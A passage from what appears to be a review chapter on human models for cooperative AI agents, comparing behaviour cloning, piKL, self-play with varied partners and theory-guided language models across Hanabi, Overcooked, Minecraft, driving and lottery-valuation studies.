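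1. *A better human model.* The researchers cloned players from about 235,000 online games. They then had piKL play 250,000 new games, anchored to this clone, with values of λ centred on 1, 2, 5 and 10. A second network learned to copy these games, with λ as one of its inputs, so it can imitate players of different strengths.
2. *A human-like best response.* They trained the agent with this network as its partner. When choosing between moves, the agent adds 0.1 · log(anchor(a)) to each move's estimated value. A move that people make ten times as often as another gets a bonus of about 0.23 points, enough to decide close calls but not to excuse a blunder.
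3. *Planning during the game.* While playing with people, the agent simulates the consequences of its moves and departs from its trained policy mainly when that policy is about to make a serious mistake.

Two copies of the original clone scored 19.72 when they always chose the most likely move. Two copies of the improved human model scored between 21.81 and 22.66, depending on λ.

In the first experiment with people, 56 players each played one game with a human expert, one with piKL3 and one with a best response to the plain clone. They had no chance to agree on conventions, and they couldn't tell from the names on the screen which partners were programs.

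| Players | With a human expert | With the best response to the clone | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

(The first row also includes two newcomers.) When paired with strangers, both agents had higher averages than human experts, but the difference between the agents was not significant. Experts did far better with each other than with either agent, probably because they share well-known conventions.

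The plain clone is worst at modelling strong players, so the researchers suspected that piKL3's advantage would show up with them. In a second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games. They averaged 22.23 points with piKL3 and 21.21 with the other agent (p = 0.097), and achieved a perfect score in 32 per cent of games with piKL3 and 23 per cent with the other (p = 0.058). Neither difference is significant at the 5 per cent level. The experiment compared only the complete systems, so the advantage, if real, could come from any of the three stages.

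Researchers now use a similar combination to build proxy humans for testing other agents. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) cloned human Hanabi players from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games. They then trained the clones further with reinforcement learning, penalising departures from human play, to make them more reliable in positions the recorded games don't cover. However, the resulting proxies may favour agents built on the same assumption about how people play.

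### Driving with half an hour of human data

A designer can instead apply the penalty during training, which avoids slow planning before every move. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) did this for simulated traffic. They first trained a policy to imitate human drivers from 30 minutes of recordings. They then trained cars by self-play, with a reward for reaching their destination and a small penalty for departing from the imitation policy. Every car in training follows the resulting policy, so it is both the agent and the agent's model of other drivers.

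In their headline results, 93 per cent of cars reached their goal and 3 per cent collided. These figures come from the 200 training scenes, with the same policy driving every car. A harder test used 10,000 new scenes in which the other vehicles repeated what human drivers had done.

| Driver | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | 44.0% | 14.4% |
| Self-play | 67.4% | 27.3% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 76.3% | 14.7% |

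The penalty nearly halved self-play's collision rate, but the rate was still no lower than the clone's. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, applied the same idea with a much faster simulator and 20 billion steps of self-play. They counted only collisions that the agent caused. With 30 minutes of human data, the rate was 0.7 per cent, compared with 2.1 per cent for self-play alone and 1.6 per cent for a leading imitation method that had learned from 52 days of driving. Increasing the human data to 30 hours brought no further improvement.

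The human data also changed how the cars drove. Without the penalty, they finished in 38 time steps on average, because reinforcement learning favours earlier rewards. With it, they took 64 steps, kept larger gaps and gave way at junctions. People want to arrive but don't usually try to arrive as soon as possible, so a model that assumed pure goal-seeking would have described them badly.

The replayed vehicles can't react to the agent, so these experiments don't show how real drivers would respond to it. In the 200 most difficult scenes, the rate of collisions the agent caused rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 per cent.

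### Putting a specific theory inside a network

Other researchers combine data with a more detailed theory than goal-seeking, for example by keeping the theory's formula and letting a neural network set its parameters for each situation. Zhu and colleagues did this for their matrix games and measured how much of a plain neural network's advantage over random guessing each model achieved. The Nash equilibrium, in which both players respond perfectly to each other, achieved 22 per cent, and a level-1 model with fixed noise and risk aversion achieved 82 per cent. A level-2 model achieved 96 per cent when networks set both the player's noise and her beliefs about the other player's noise. Letting the depth of reasoning vary too added only one percentage point, so most of what the fixed model missed seems to come from noise rather than depth of reasoning.

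A theory can also generate training data. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) used BEAST, an existing theory of how people choose between gambles, to predict choices in about 100,000 invented problems. They trained a network on these predictions, then on real choices. On a small public benchmark, the network's squared error was 24 per cent lower than that of the best earlier model. Yang and colleagues' method similarly teaches a network to cook before it copies people, but the network first learns from good play instead of BEAST's predictions.

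Bourgin and colleagues also collected a much larger dataset, on which starting from a theory helped more when there was less training data. With 1 per cent of the data, the network that started from the theory had an error of 0.016, against 0.039 for one that started without it. With all the data, the errors were 0.00945 and 0.00947, so the second network had learned from the human data almost everything that the theory could have added.

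A simpler option is to give a theory's predictions to a learning algorithm as extra inputs. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports a competition with 20 entries to predict choices between gambles. The winner combined machine learning with BEAST in this way, but a purely behavioural model came second and was not significantly worse. The only entry that used no behavioural theory came 16th. The competition supplied data on only 210 problems, so it favoured methods that need little data. None of these three studies tested an agent that works with people.

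### Planning time, λ and the choice of reward

Planning in piKL3 takes a lot of computation. Simulating 10,000 continuations at each move takes about five minutes per game on one graphics processor, and the researchers needed 500 processors for 42 hours to produce the games for their human model. The driving method avoids most of this computation by using the penalty only in training, which takes 15 hours on one consumer processor.

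λ is a harder problem, because the value that predicts individual actions best may not produce a realistic overall performance. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), which uses piKL to model people building houses in Minecraft, the setting with the lowest cross-entropy built much more slowly than real people, while a looser one built faster than they did for the first ten minutes. A designer has to decide which kind of realism matters for the agent.

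The choice of reward matters most, because piKL can make a correct prediction wrong if the designer misjudges what people want. Suppose a clone correctly predicts that people accept $2 out of $10 in the ultimatum game only 20 per cent of the time. If the designer uses money as the reward, accepting is worth 2 and refusing 0, and piKL with λ = 1 raises the predicted chance of acceptance to 65 per cent. If the designer instead uses Fehr and Schmidt's utility with α = 1, accepting is worth −4 and the prediction falls to about 0.5 per cent, which is also wrong. The clone's prediction already reflects people's dislike of unfair offers, so adding this utility counts that dislike twice.

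Chess, Hanabi and Diplomacy avoid most of this difficulty because their rules define the score and most players want a high one. Someone who asks an assistant for help with a letter has no score that a planner could use. The designer would have to infer her goal from her behaviour, and as with logit choice, the same behaviour can have more than one explanation.

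## Which kind of model makes a better teammate

Accurate predictions don't guarantee a good teammate, so a fair comparison of human models has to test the agents they produce. Most researchers test those agents with simulated partners, because studies with people are slow and expensive. But in Carroll and colleagues' kitchens, the clone-trained agent's advantage shrank with real people, so results with simulated partners are weaker evidence than results with people, even when they come from much larger experiments.

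### Building a house from a hidden plan

*AssistanceZero*, by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, compares eight human models on a single task, building a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. The builder sees the finished house as a transparent blueprint. The assistant can't see it and can't ask about it, so it must infer the plan from the builder's actions. The space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Both players gain a point when either correctly places or removes a block, and both lose one for every mistake. This makes it a common-payoff game, but only the builder knows which actions will earn points.

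Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions with five people. In half of the sessions the person built alone. In the other half an experienced player, who couldn't see the blueprint either, acted as the assistant. The team then made eight models of the builder:

- Two *reward-seekers* learned to build from the points alone, without recordings. One used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a bonus for randomness that makes it approximate logit choice. The other used AlphaZero, a method that combines learning with planning and is best known for chess and Go.
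- Three *clones* copied the recordings: one the solo sessions, one the assisted sessions, and one all 18.
- Three *piKL models* each added planning for reward to one of the clones.

| Human model | Cross-entropy, person alone | Cross-entropy, person with assistant | House built after 5 min | After 10 min | After 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker (PPO) | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
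| Reward-seeker (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Clone, solo sessions | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 30% | 58% |
| Clone, assisted sessions | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 40% | 71% |
| Clone, all sessions | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, solo sessions | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40% | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, assisted sessions | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42% | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, all sessions | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
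| Real people | – | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

(The last three columns show each model building alone.)

The reward-seekers are very bad at predicting people. The best clone's cross-entropy of 1.89 corresponds to giving the person's actual action a probability of about 15 per cent, compared with about one in 200,000 for the PPO model. The game has a little over 20,000 actions, most of them impossible at any given moment, so a blind guess among all of them would have a cross-entropy of about 10, which is better than the PPO model's. The PPO model gave high probability to efficient moves, and people often did something else. It also nearly finished the house in five minutes, while people built less than half of it in that time.

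The clones, by contrast, predict single actions best but build too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the slowness to compounding errors. The piKL models are slightly less accurate, with a larger gap when the person has help, but they build at close to human speed.

### Which model trained the best assistant

Laidlaw and colleagues trained one assistant on each of the eight models, then paired every assistant with each model as the builder for 100 episodes. The piKL models seemed to produce the best assistants, judged by how much of the house the pair finished and how few actions the builder needed. The reward-seekers produced the worst. But six of the eight builders were clones or piKL models based on clones, so an assistant trained on a reward-seeker was tested with few builders like the one it had trained on.

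The team chose the assistant trained on the piKL model of all 18 sessions. When that same model acted as the builder on houses the assistant had not seen before, the assistant built 26 per cent of the house and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179.

The training method mattered too. In an earlier test with a cloned builder, assistants trained with PPO built at most 7 per cent of the house, even after extensive tuning. Assistants trained with the method the paper is named after built 27 per cent with the same kind of builder. This method trains a network to predict the hidden house and the builder's next action, and the assistant uses these predictions to plan ahead. A designer who had tried only PPO might have wrongly blamed the human model for the poor results.

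Sixteen people then tested the chosen assistant. Each built the same house once for practice and then four more times in varying order: alone, with the piKL-trained assistant, with a fine-tuned baseline, and with a human expert. They rated each assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

| Assistant | Average helpfulness rating | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned baseline | 1.7 | 1.4–2.0 |
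| Trained on the piKL model | 3.1 | 2.7–3.5 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | 3.5–4.5 |

People also needed significantly fewer actions with the piKL-trained assistant than when they built alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. For example, if they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break other misplaced blocks.

We can't tell from the gap between 3.1 and 1.7 which human model is better, because the baseline isn't a best response to a human model. Laidlaw and colleagues trained the baseline network to continue a builder's work without seeing the blueprint, and then to copy the expert assistant in the recordings. The other assistant, by contrast, learned which actions would help. People never tried the assistants trained on the plain clones or the reward-seekers, so the ranking of the eight human models comes entirely from simulation.

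The study also tested only one theory of behaviour, that people seek reward with more or less noise. It did not test inequity aversion, which would have added nothing because the players share every point. A level-k model might have helped, since a builder who expects the assistant to dig the foundations may start somewhere else, but none of the eight models includes the builder's expectations about the assistant. The failure of the reward-seeking models is strong evidence against assuming near-perfect builders, but it provides little evidence about richer theories.

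### Fictitious Co-Play against a clone

Some researchers train agents without human recordings. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced Fictitious Co-Play and tested it in Overcooked. They trained 32 agents separately through self-play and kept an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each. They then trained a new agent as the best response to all 96 versions. Because the 32 agents had learned separately, they could follow different conventions, so the new agent had to adapt to its partner to do well with all of them.

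When paired with simulated partners, this agent did better than one trained on a clone of human play, even when the partner was a proxy human cloned from the same set of recordings. Removing the unskilled early-version partners from training cut the agent's deliveries with the proxy from 10.6 to 4.7 per game.

The result held with real people. Each of 114 participants played 20 one-minute games with various agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soup than teams with the clone-trained agent (p < 0.001). People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent, though this result was only just significant (p = 0.047). A possible reason is that it used both cooking pots about equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly favoured one. People also stand still a lot, which an agent trained only with skilled partners will rarely have encountered.

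But the clone was trained on very little data. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per kitchen, less than half as many as Carroll and colleagues, and used half of the data for the proxy. The clones also performed poorly in two of the five kitchens. The experiment shows that varied simulated partners can beat a clone made from a few games, but it doesn't show that human data are useless.

### The ranking reverses

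*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches again, with 80 people and two difficult kitchens. One was Counter Circuit, from the original five. The other was a new kitchen in which players could make onion or tomato soup, and adding the wrong ingredient could ruin the dish. This time the clone-trained agent easily beat Fictitious Co-Play in both.

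| Partners used in training | Human data | Score with people, Counter Circuit | Score with people, two-soup kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | No | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| CoMeDi | No | 56.9 | 27.1 |
| Maximum Entropy Population | No | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Clone | Yes | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Generated from Maximum Entropy Population | No | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Generated from Maximum Entropy Population and human games | Yes | 91.1 | 93.1 |

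Maximum Entropy Population and CoMeDi are successors to Fictitious Co-Play that push the simulated partners to differ more. Maximum Entropy Population rewards variety in the population's actions. CoMeDi, from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), searches for partners that play well with themselves but badly with one another, since such partners must be following different conventions. In that paper's study with people, CoMeDi was the only agent to beat the average score with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). In the two-soup kitchen it came last because its partners never learned to use tomatoes.

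The clone did much better here than in Strouse and colleagues' study partly because it had more data, with 15 long games in Counter Circuit and 38 shorter ones in the new kitchen. Liang and colleagues also trained Fictitious Co-Play with only eight self-play agents instead of 32. This probably weakened it but is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since the same reduction lowered deliveries only from 10.6 to 9.1 in Strouse and colleagues' simulated tests. The kitchen clearly matters as well. The clone-trained agent lost to two of the three simulated populations in Counter Circuit but beat all three in the two-soup kitchen, where partners have more ways to misunderstand each other.

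The best agent trained with partners modeled on both simulated players and human games. Liang and colleagues trained a network to compress each recorded game into 16 numbers that capture a player's style, and to predict the player's next action from those numbers and the game so far. Choosing new numbers produces a new partner, often with a style between those of the recorded players. The team first trained the network on simulated players, then adjusted it with the human games. They chose the numbers for new partners mostly from the range found in the human games.

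This is close to Yang and colleagues' method of learning to cook before copying people, which had been tested only in simulation. With real people, the combination clearly beat the clone-trained agent in Counter Circuit, but its lead in the two-soup kitchen was not significant (p = 0.426).

Testing only with a proxy human would have hidden this advantage. When Liang and colleagues tested the same methods with a proxy in Counter Circuit, the combined approach learned faster but finished no higher than the clone-trained agent. With people, the combined approach scored 91 and the clone-trained agent scored 54. They conclude that an agent trained on a clone can exploit quirks that the clone shares with the proxy, so they rely on the human study to compare agents that used human data.

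### Later agents without human data

Since then, researchers have improved the simulated partners in several ways. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, use a generator like the one above, trained only on simulated players, and add an adversary that searches it for partners the agent handles badly. The danger is that the adversary will simply find partners who sabotage the game. It therefore earns

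regret = (partner's score with itself) − (partner's score with the agent).

If a partner scores 100 with a copy of itself and 40 with the agent, the regret is 60, and the agent has something to learn from it. Choosing a partner that can't score with anyone gains the adversary nothing, because the regret is zero. The adversary also can't alter the generator, which has learned only from players who were trying to cooperate. In tests with real people, the resulting agent did better than five rivals, including Liang and colleagues' generated partners.

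Other researchers vary the training kitchen. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained an agent only with itself, but across a vast number of computer-generated kitchens. A fixed routine is of little use when the layout keeps changing, so the agent has to learn more general habits, such as keeping out of its partner's way. When eighty people played with it in two kitchens it had not trained in, it scored significantly higher than Fictitious Co-Play, which had trained in those kitchens.

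However, it scored lower than E3T, an agent that had practised there with a partner whose moves were partly random. People still rated Jha and colleagues' agent as more adaptable, less frustrating and more enjoyable to work with, and it bumped into them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that it may lose points by following people who are playing badly. Which agent is the better teammate then depends on whether the designer cares more about the score or the human partner's experience. Strouse and colleagues found a milder mismatch between score and preference, with people preferring the clone-trained agent to one trained in a mixed population although the two delivered about as much soup.

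In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) vary both the partner and the kitchen. Their agent also has to predict the next state of the game, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner. When it played with 73 people, again in two unfamiliar kitchens, it scored significantly higher than all five agents it was compared with, including Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi and Jha and colleagues' agent. People also found it more adaptable and less frustrating.

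More varied partners can't be the whole explanation. By Zhang and colleagues' measure, their simulated partners were about as varied as Fictitious Co-Play's (0.30 versus 0.31) and less varied than CoMeDi's (0.43).

Two further studies tested their agents with people. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) concentrates training on the combinations of partner and kitchen in which the agent scores worst, and reports better coordination than with three other ways of choosing kitchens. With a proxy human, choosing by low score worked better than choosing by regret. Chaudhary and colleagues preferred regret, but the two teams calculate it differently. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) trains with varied and deliberately imperfect partners, and reports that the benefit carried over to 40 real players.

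These results strongly suggest that an agent can be a good teammate in Overcooked without human recordings, but they don't show that leaving the recordings out makes it a better one. Neither Jha and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested a clone-trained agent with people, and Liang and colleagues got their best scores by adding human data to simulated partners.

All these agents also learn from a score that the designer supplies. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup, even though it takes more moves. An agent trained with Fictitious Co-Play disrupts this person's plan because its training partners all make onion soup, the efficient choice. The paper adds training partners with different preferences, even when these lower the score, which brings back an assumption about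 what people want. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method may produce poor partners when people approach a task differently from its reward function. The Minecraft assistant partly avoids this problem because it trained on many possible goals, but those goals came from houses that people had designed.

### Prediction accuracy and teamwork

In the Minecraft study, assistants trained with very inaccurate human models performed badly, but the best assistant wasn't trained with the most accurate model. Cross-entropy differed little among the clones and piKL models, and how realistically they built over a whole session seems to have mattered more. Cross-entropy measures how well a model predicts each action, whereas an assistant trains on whole sessions with the model. A model that builds too slowly may give the assistant too little practice with the later stages of a house.

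The success of Fictitious Co-Play suggests another reason why a more accurate model of people does not always make a better teammate. Suppose 70 per cent of people walk clockwise round a counter and the rest go the other way. An agent that always goes clockwise earns 10 points with the first group and 0 with the second, an average of 7. An agent that waits to see which way its partner goes earns 8 with everybody.

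One human model predicts that 85 per cent of people go clockwise, and another predicts an even split. The first is slightly more accurate, with a cross-entropy of 0.683 against 0.693. But when an agent trains with it, always going clockwise earns 8.5 points, so the agent never learns to wait, and it earns 7 with real people. The agent trained on the even split learns to wait and earns 8. A model that covers every partner the agent might meet can therefore be more useful than one with more accurate proportions. But if 95 per cent of people went clockwise, preparing for the few who don't would leave the agent that waits with 1.5 points less per game than one that always goes clockwise.

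Zhang and colleagues measured how well their agent predicted people's movements while playing with them, which few studies have done. The agent did better than chance, although it had never trained on human data, and its predictions were more accurate in games with higher scores. Skilled players may be easier to predict, so this doesn't show that better predictions caused the higher scores. Removing the prediction task lowered the agent's scores, but Zhang and colleagues tested this only with simulated partners.

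The field still lacks an experiment that trains agents in the same way on a theory-based model, a clone, a combined model and a varied simulated population, then pairs them all with the same people. Existing studies cover only parts of it. In Hanabi and Diplomacy, people played with agents based on piKL and with best responses to a plain clone, but neither comparison showed clearly which was better. Gal and colleagues' negotiator, which used learned social preferences, faced human and game-theoretic rivals but no clone.

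The experiment should also measure each model's cross-entropy on the same people and each agent's score with a proxy human, to show whether either predicts the result. Simmons and colleagues plan to do part of this with a moon-landing game in which one player fires the main engine and the other the side thrusters. Their agents, trained with partners that have human reaction times, have so far done as well as the strongest rival agents when paired with unfamiliar simulated partners. An upcoming study will check whether people rank the agents in the same order. Laidlaw and colleagues have already trained a Minecraft assistant on each of their eight human models, so a first version of the experiment needs only new sessions with people.

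## Which kind of model holds up in new situations

Most agents in the kitchen and Hanabi experiments met people in a task they had trained for. Outside the laboratory, an agent will also face tasks in which nobody has recorded how people behave. People often argue that a theory's predictions should carry over to these tasks because it describes why people act, whereas a fitted network has only learned what they did in the old task. The economist Annie Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, notes that machine learning can now outperform classic economic models at predictions ranging from bargaining outcomes to choices under uncertainty. But most such comparisons test a model on more data of the kind it was fitted to, so they don't show whether theories predict better in new tasks.

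### Measuring how well predictions transfer

The most careful test involved predicting how people value lotteries rather than how partners behave. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025) collected data on 44 groups of people from 14 experimental papers. For each of several lotteries with two possible prizes, participants had stated their *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount of money they considered just as good as the lottery. The researchers fitted models to one group and used them to predict another group's answers.

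Two of the models come from economics. Expected utility theory has one parameter here, for how quickly extra money loses its value to a person. Cumulative prospect theory has four. Two describe how people value gains and losses, and two describe how they distort probabilities. If the larger prize has probability p, people treat it as if it had the weight

w(p) = δ · p^γ / (δ · p^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

With δ = 1 and γ = 0.5, a 10 per cent chance counts as 25 per cent and a 90 per cent chance as 75 per cent.

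The other two models are general-purpose learning algorithms, which economists often call black boxes. A *random forest* averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree uses yes-or-no questions about prizes and probabilities to sort lotteries into groups, then predicts one number for each group. *Kernel regression* bases its prediction for a new lottery mostly on the recorded lotteries that resemble it.

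Write f_T for a model fitted to training group T, and S for the data from a new group. The *transfer error* is

e(f_T, S),

the typical size of the model's mistakes on the new group, in dollars. This number is hard to compare across groups, because some are difficult for any model to predict. Andrews and colleagues therefore also calculate the *transfer shortfall*,

e(f_T, S) / (lowest error on S of any model fitted to S itself).

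The shortfall is 1 when the transferred model does as well as the best model fitted directly to the new group, and 2 when its error is twice as large. Andrews and colleagues called this ratio the *normalised transfer error* in the 2023 version of the paper.

When trained and tested within a single group, the black boxes were slightly better. Each had a lower error than both theories in 38 of the 44 groups. The results were different when the models were trained on one group and tested on another. The ranges below run from the 5th to the 95th percentile across all pairs of training and test groups.

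| Model | Average error within a group, relative to the forest | Transfer error | Transfer shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.21 | $2.56–16.41 | 1.04–2.14 |
| Prospect theory | 1.06 | $2.46–15.99 | 1.02–2.62 |
| Random forest | 1 | $2.71–31.39 | 1.02–6.42 |
| Kernel regression | about 1 | $2.75–33.62 | 1.02–5.33 |

Every model transfers almost perfectly in the easiest cases, but in the bad cases the black boxes make errors about twice as large as the theories do. The random forest predicted better than prospect theory in about 35 per cent of pairs, but rarely by much. In the other pairs it sometimes predicted much worse, and in the worst pair its error was almost 33 times as large as prospect theory's. Expected utility theory, the least accurate model within a group, had the smallest shortfall at the 95th percentile.

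The ranges also serve as forecasts. If a new group comes from the same broad population of groups as the 44, the result should fall inside the range with a probability of at least

(2 · 0.95 − 1) · (44 − 1) / (44 + 1) = 0.86.

An agent's designer can reasonably assume this condition holds if the next users resemble past ones in the ways that past users resembled each other. The assumption is doubtful if the designer picked the past users because they were easy to recruit. Andrews and colleagues also found that when the new group comes from a different population, prospect theory kept its advantage over the forest in the bad cases under a wide range of assumptions.

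### New people or new lotteries

One explanation is that black-box models are too flexible and memorise the quirks of one group of people. If so, they should do badly whenever they are used with a different group.

Andrews and colleagues could test this because 30 of their groups came from a single study, which asked people in 30 countries about almost the same 28 lotteries. When the researchers trained the models on one country and tested them on another, the theories and the black boxes had nearly identical transfer errors. They then split the same data by lottery instead, so that a model had to learn from people's answers about one lottery and predict their answers about another. In this test, the black boxes trailed the theories by more than in the main test.

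Their example shows why. Suppose people in the training data value a coin flip between $10 and nothing at $3. A decision tree trained only on this lottery predicts $3 for every lottery. Expected utility theory also gives $3 for the coin flip if it assumes that the value of z dollars is about z^0.58. If another group values the coin flip at $4, both models are wrong by $1.

Both models are now used to predict how people value a new lottery, which pays $20 with a probability of 10 per cent and $10 otherwise. People value it at $11. The tree still predicts $3, although the lottery never pays less than $10. Expected utility theory predicts about $10.90. It uses no more information about these people than the tree does, but it contains a rule that relates one lottery to another. Even if that rule is only roughly right, it excludes absurd predictions such as $3.

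Flexibility is also a poor explanation because prospect theory is itself quite flexible. With four parameters, it can come close to most plausible patterns of answers about two-prize lotteries.

The variety of the training data seems to matter more. In three of the 44 groups, all the lotteries had the same two prizes and only the probabilities differed. When one of these groups supplied the training data, the forest's error averaged about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with 1.4 times for the other training groups. Training on three groups at once also narrowed the gap. It is therefore useful for a designer to check, before fitting any model, whether the recordings vary in the way the new task will differ from them.

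These black boxes were off-the-shelf algorithms with default settings, and neither was a neural network trained on a broad range of other tasks. Centaur's good predictions for gambles with three options fit the same explanation, since its training data covered both fewer and more options.

A theory can also supply some of the variety in a network's training data. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* describes a network trained first on artificial data from an economic model and then on real data, much as Bourgin and colleagues did with gambles. It predicted option prices substantially better than either the economic model or a network trained only on real data. However, market prices are very different from the behaviour of a single partner, and even the lottery experiments involve no partner.

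### Language models that apply a theory to new games

Every lottery in those experiments is described by two prizes and a probability. But a partner in a new game may face a rule that no earlier game contained, and an ordinary network has no input for it. Theories have a similar problem, because somebody has to work out how to apply them. For level-k, for instance, somebody has to specify how level 0 behaves in each new game.

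In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) prompt a language model with a description of the theory and the rules of the game, and ask it to choose as a person would.

In the first game, two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 extra. A level-0 player asks for 20, a level-1 player undercuts her with 19, a level-2 player chooses 18, and so on. In the original experiment with 108 students, 62 per cent chose 17 or 18. OpenAI's GPT-4o, with no further instructions, chose 19 in 87 per cent of its games.

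Manning and Horton wrote ten prompts, most of which describe how many steps ahead a person thinks. They then searched for the mixture of prompts that best reproduced the students' choices. Almost half the weight went to a prompt for people who vary between levels 1, 2 and 3, and another third to one for people who vary between levels 0 and 5. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's choices and the students' fell from 2.7 to 0.3.

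The same mixture also worked without refitting in two variants of the game with different payoffs. Its divergence was 0.15 in one variant and 0.28 in the other, compared with 0.93 and 0.95 for the plain model. The researchers also fitted a mixture of prompts that each told the model to always pick a particular number. This mixture reproduced the original data perfectly but failed on the variants because it couldn't respond to the new payoffs. A designer who tested both mixtures only on more data from the original game would have preferred the wrong one.

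In a much larger main test, Manning and Horton varied six features of the game, including the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rule for winning it, to create 883,320 different games, some cooperative and some competitive. They drew 1,500 at random and recruited 4,500 people to play one game each, which yielded 4,249 usable choices in 1,490 games. They had fixed the mixture of prompts months earlier, using only the students' choices in the first game.

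The table shows how much probability the theory-guided agents gave to people's actual choices, compared with each alternative.

| Alternative | Probability from the theory-guided agents, relative to the alternative |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without the theory | 1.54 times |
| Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5 | 1.48 times |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 times |
| Equal probability for every choice | 1.22 times |

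All four differences are statistically significant. The researchers drew the games at random, so the averages should also hold for the rest of the 883,320 games. Most tests of human models provide weaker grounds for generalizing.

However, the last row makes the theory-guided agents' win over the cognitive hierarchy less impressive. The figures imply that guessing evenly among all the choices gave people's actual choices about 1.2 times as much probability as the cognitive hierarchy did. Guessing evenly also beat the Nash equilibrium and the plain language model. Of the models in the table, only the theory-guided agents did better than guessing.

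The cognitive hierarchy probably did badly because this version makes every player above level 0 choose an exact best response. With τ = 1.5, about 78 per cent of the probability goes to the few actions that are best responses at some level. In a game with ten choices, any other action gets only about 2 per cent, against 10 per cent under blind guessing, so the model is penalised heavily whenever a person reasons a little differently. Logit noise at the higher levels would reduce these penalties. Manning and Horton also had to take τ from earlier studies because they had no data on the new games. They added this comparison after registering their plans for the experiment.

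The result is therefore weak evidence against theories of limited reasoning in general. The winning agents use a looser form of such a theory themselves, and the language model predicts what a shallow thinker would find obvious in each game, so they resemble a combined model. Their absolute accuracy was moderate. In games with roughly 5 to 20 choices, 24 per cent of people made the choice that the agents ranked most likely, and 53 per cent made one of the top three.

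Newer language models might need less help from the theory, or apply it better, but their behaviour may be inconsistent. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (Dong, Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) studied seven standard economic decision problems and found that a language model's behaviour in one version of a problem often failed to carry over to another version with the same structure. A prompt that imitates people well in one game may therefore fail in another for reasons unrelated to how people behave. Testing on a large random sample of games, as Manning and Horton did, is a good way to check for this.

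### A merge that depends on the other driver

Better predictions in a new situation help an agent only if they lead to better actions. Swamy and colleagues studied this in a driving simulation where the robot's best action works only because the other driver reacts.

The robot's car is in the middle lane of a three-lane road, and two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes. A human driver is behind the robot, in the left or middle lane. The robot can let her pass and then move left behind her, or it can move left in front of her, in which case she will slow down to make room. The second plan has a higher reward because the robot loses less time, but it looks dangerous to a robot that expects her to keep the same speed.

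The researchers designed the scene to make this reaction matter. In an earlier version of the study, the robot came up behind a driver to get her to move out of its way. Even wrong predictions almost always had her leaving the lane, so almost any human model led to the right plan.

Their theory-based model assumes that the driver picks the plan with the highest reward, where the reward is a weighted sum

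θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θ₅φ₅.

The five features φ measure how well she avoids other cars, keeps to the middle of her lane, makes progress, avoids harsh steering and acceleration, and stays on the road. *Inverse reinforcement learning* estimates the weights θ from recorded driving by looking for values that would make that driving a good choice. The model also assumes that the driver knows what the robot is about to do and responds as well as she can, which Swamy and colleagues admit is a very strong assumption. The robot works out her best response to each plan it considers, then chooses the plan that goes best given that response.

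The learned model is a neural network with three layers of 128 units. It predicts the driver's plan from the recent movements of both cars, their current positions and the robot's plan. The robot uses these predictions to choose its own plan just as it does with the theory-based model, so the comparison varies only which model makes the predictions.

Both models learned first from recordings of the human driving alone, then from recordings in which the robot drove near her at a constant speed. The theory-based robot merged in front of her before it had any recordings of the two cars together, and it improved with more data. The robot with the network let her pass, and more constant-speed recordings didn't change that.

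A simplified version of the prediction problem shows why. Suppose the driver's speed is

speed = a + b · m,

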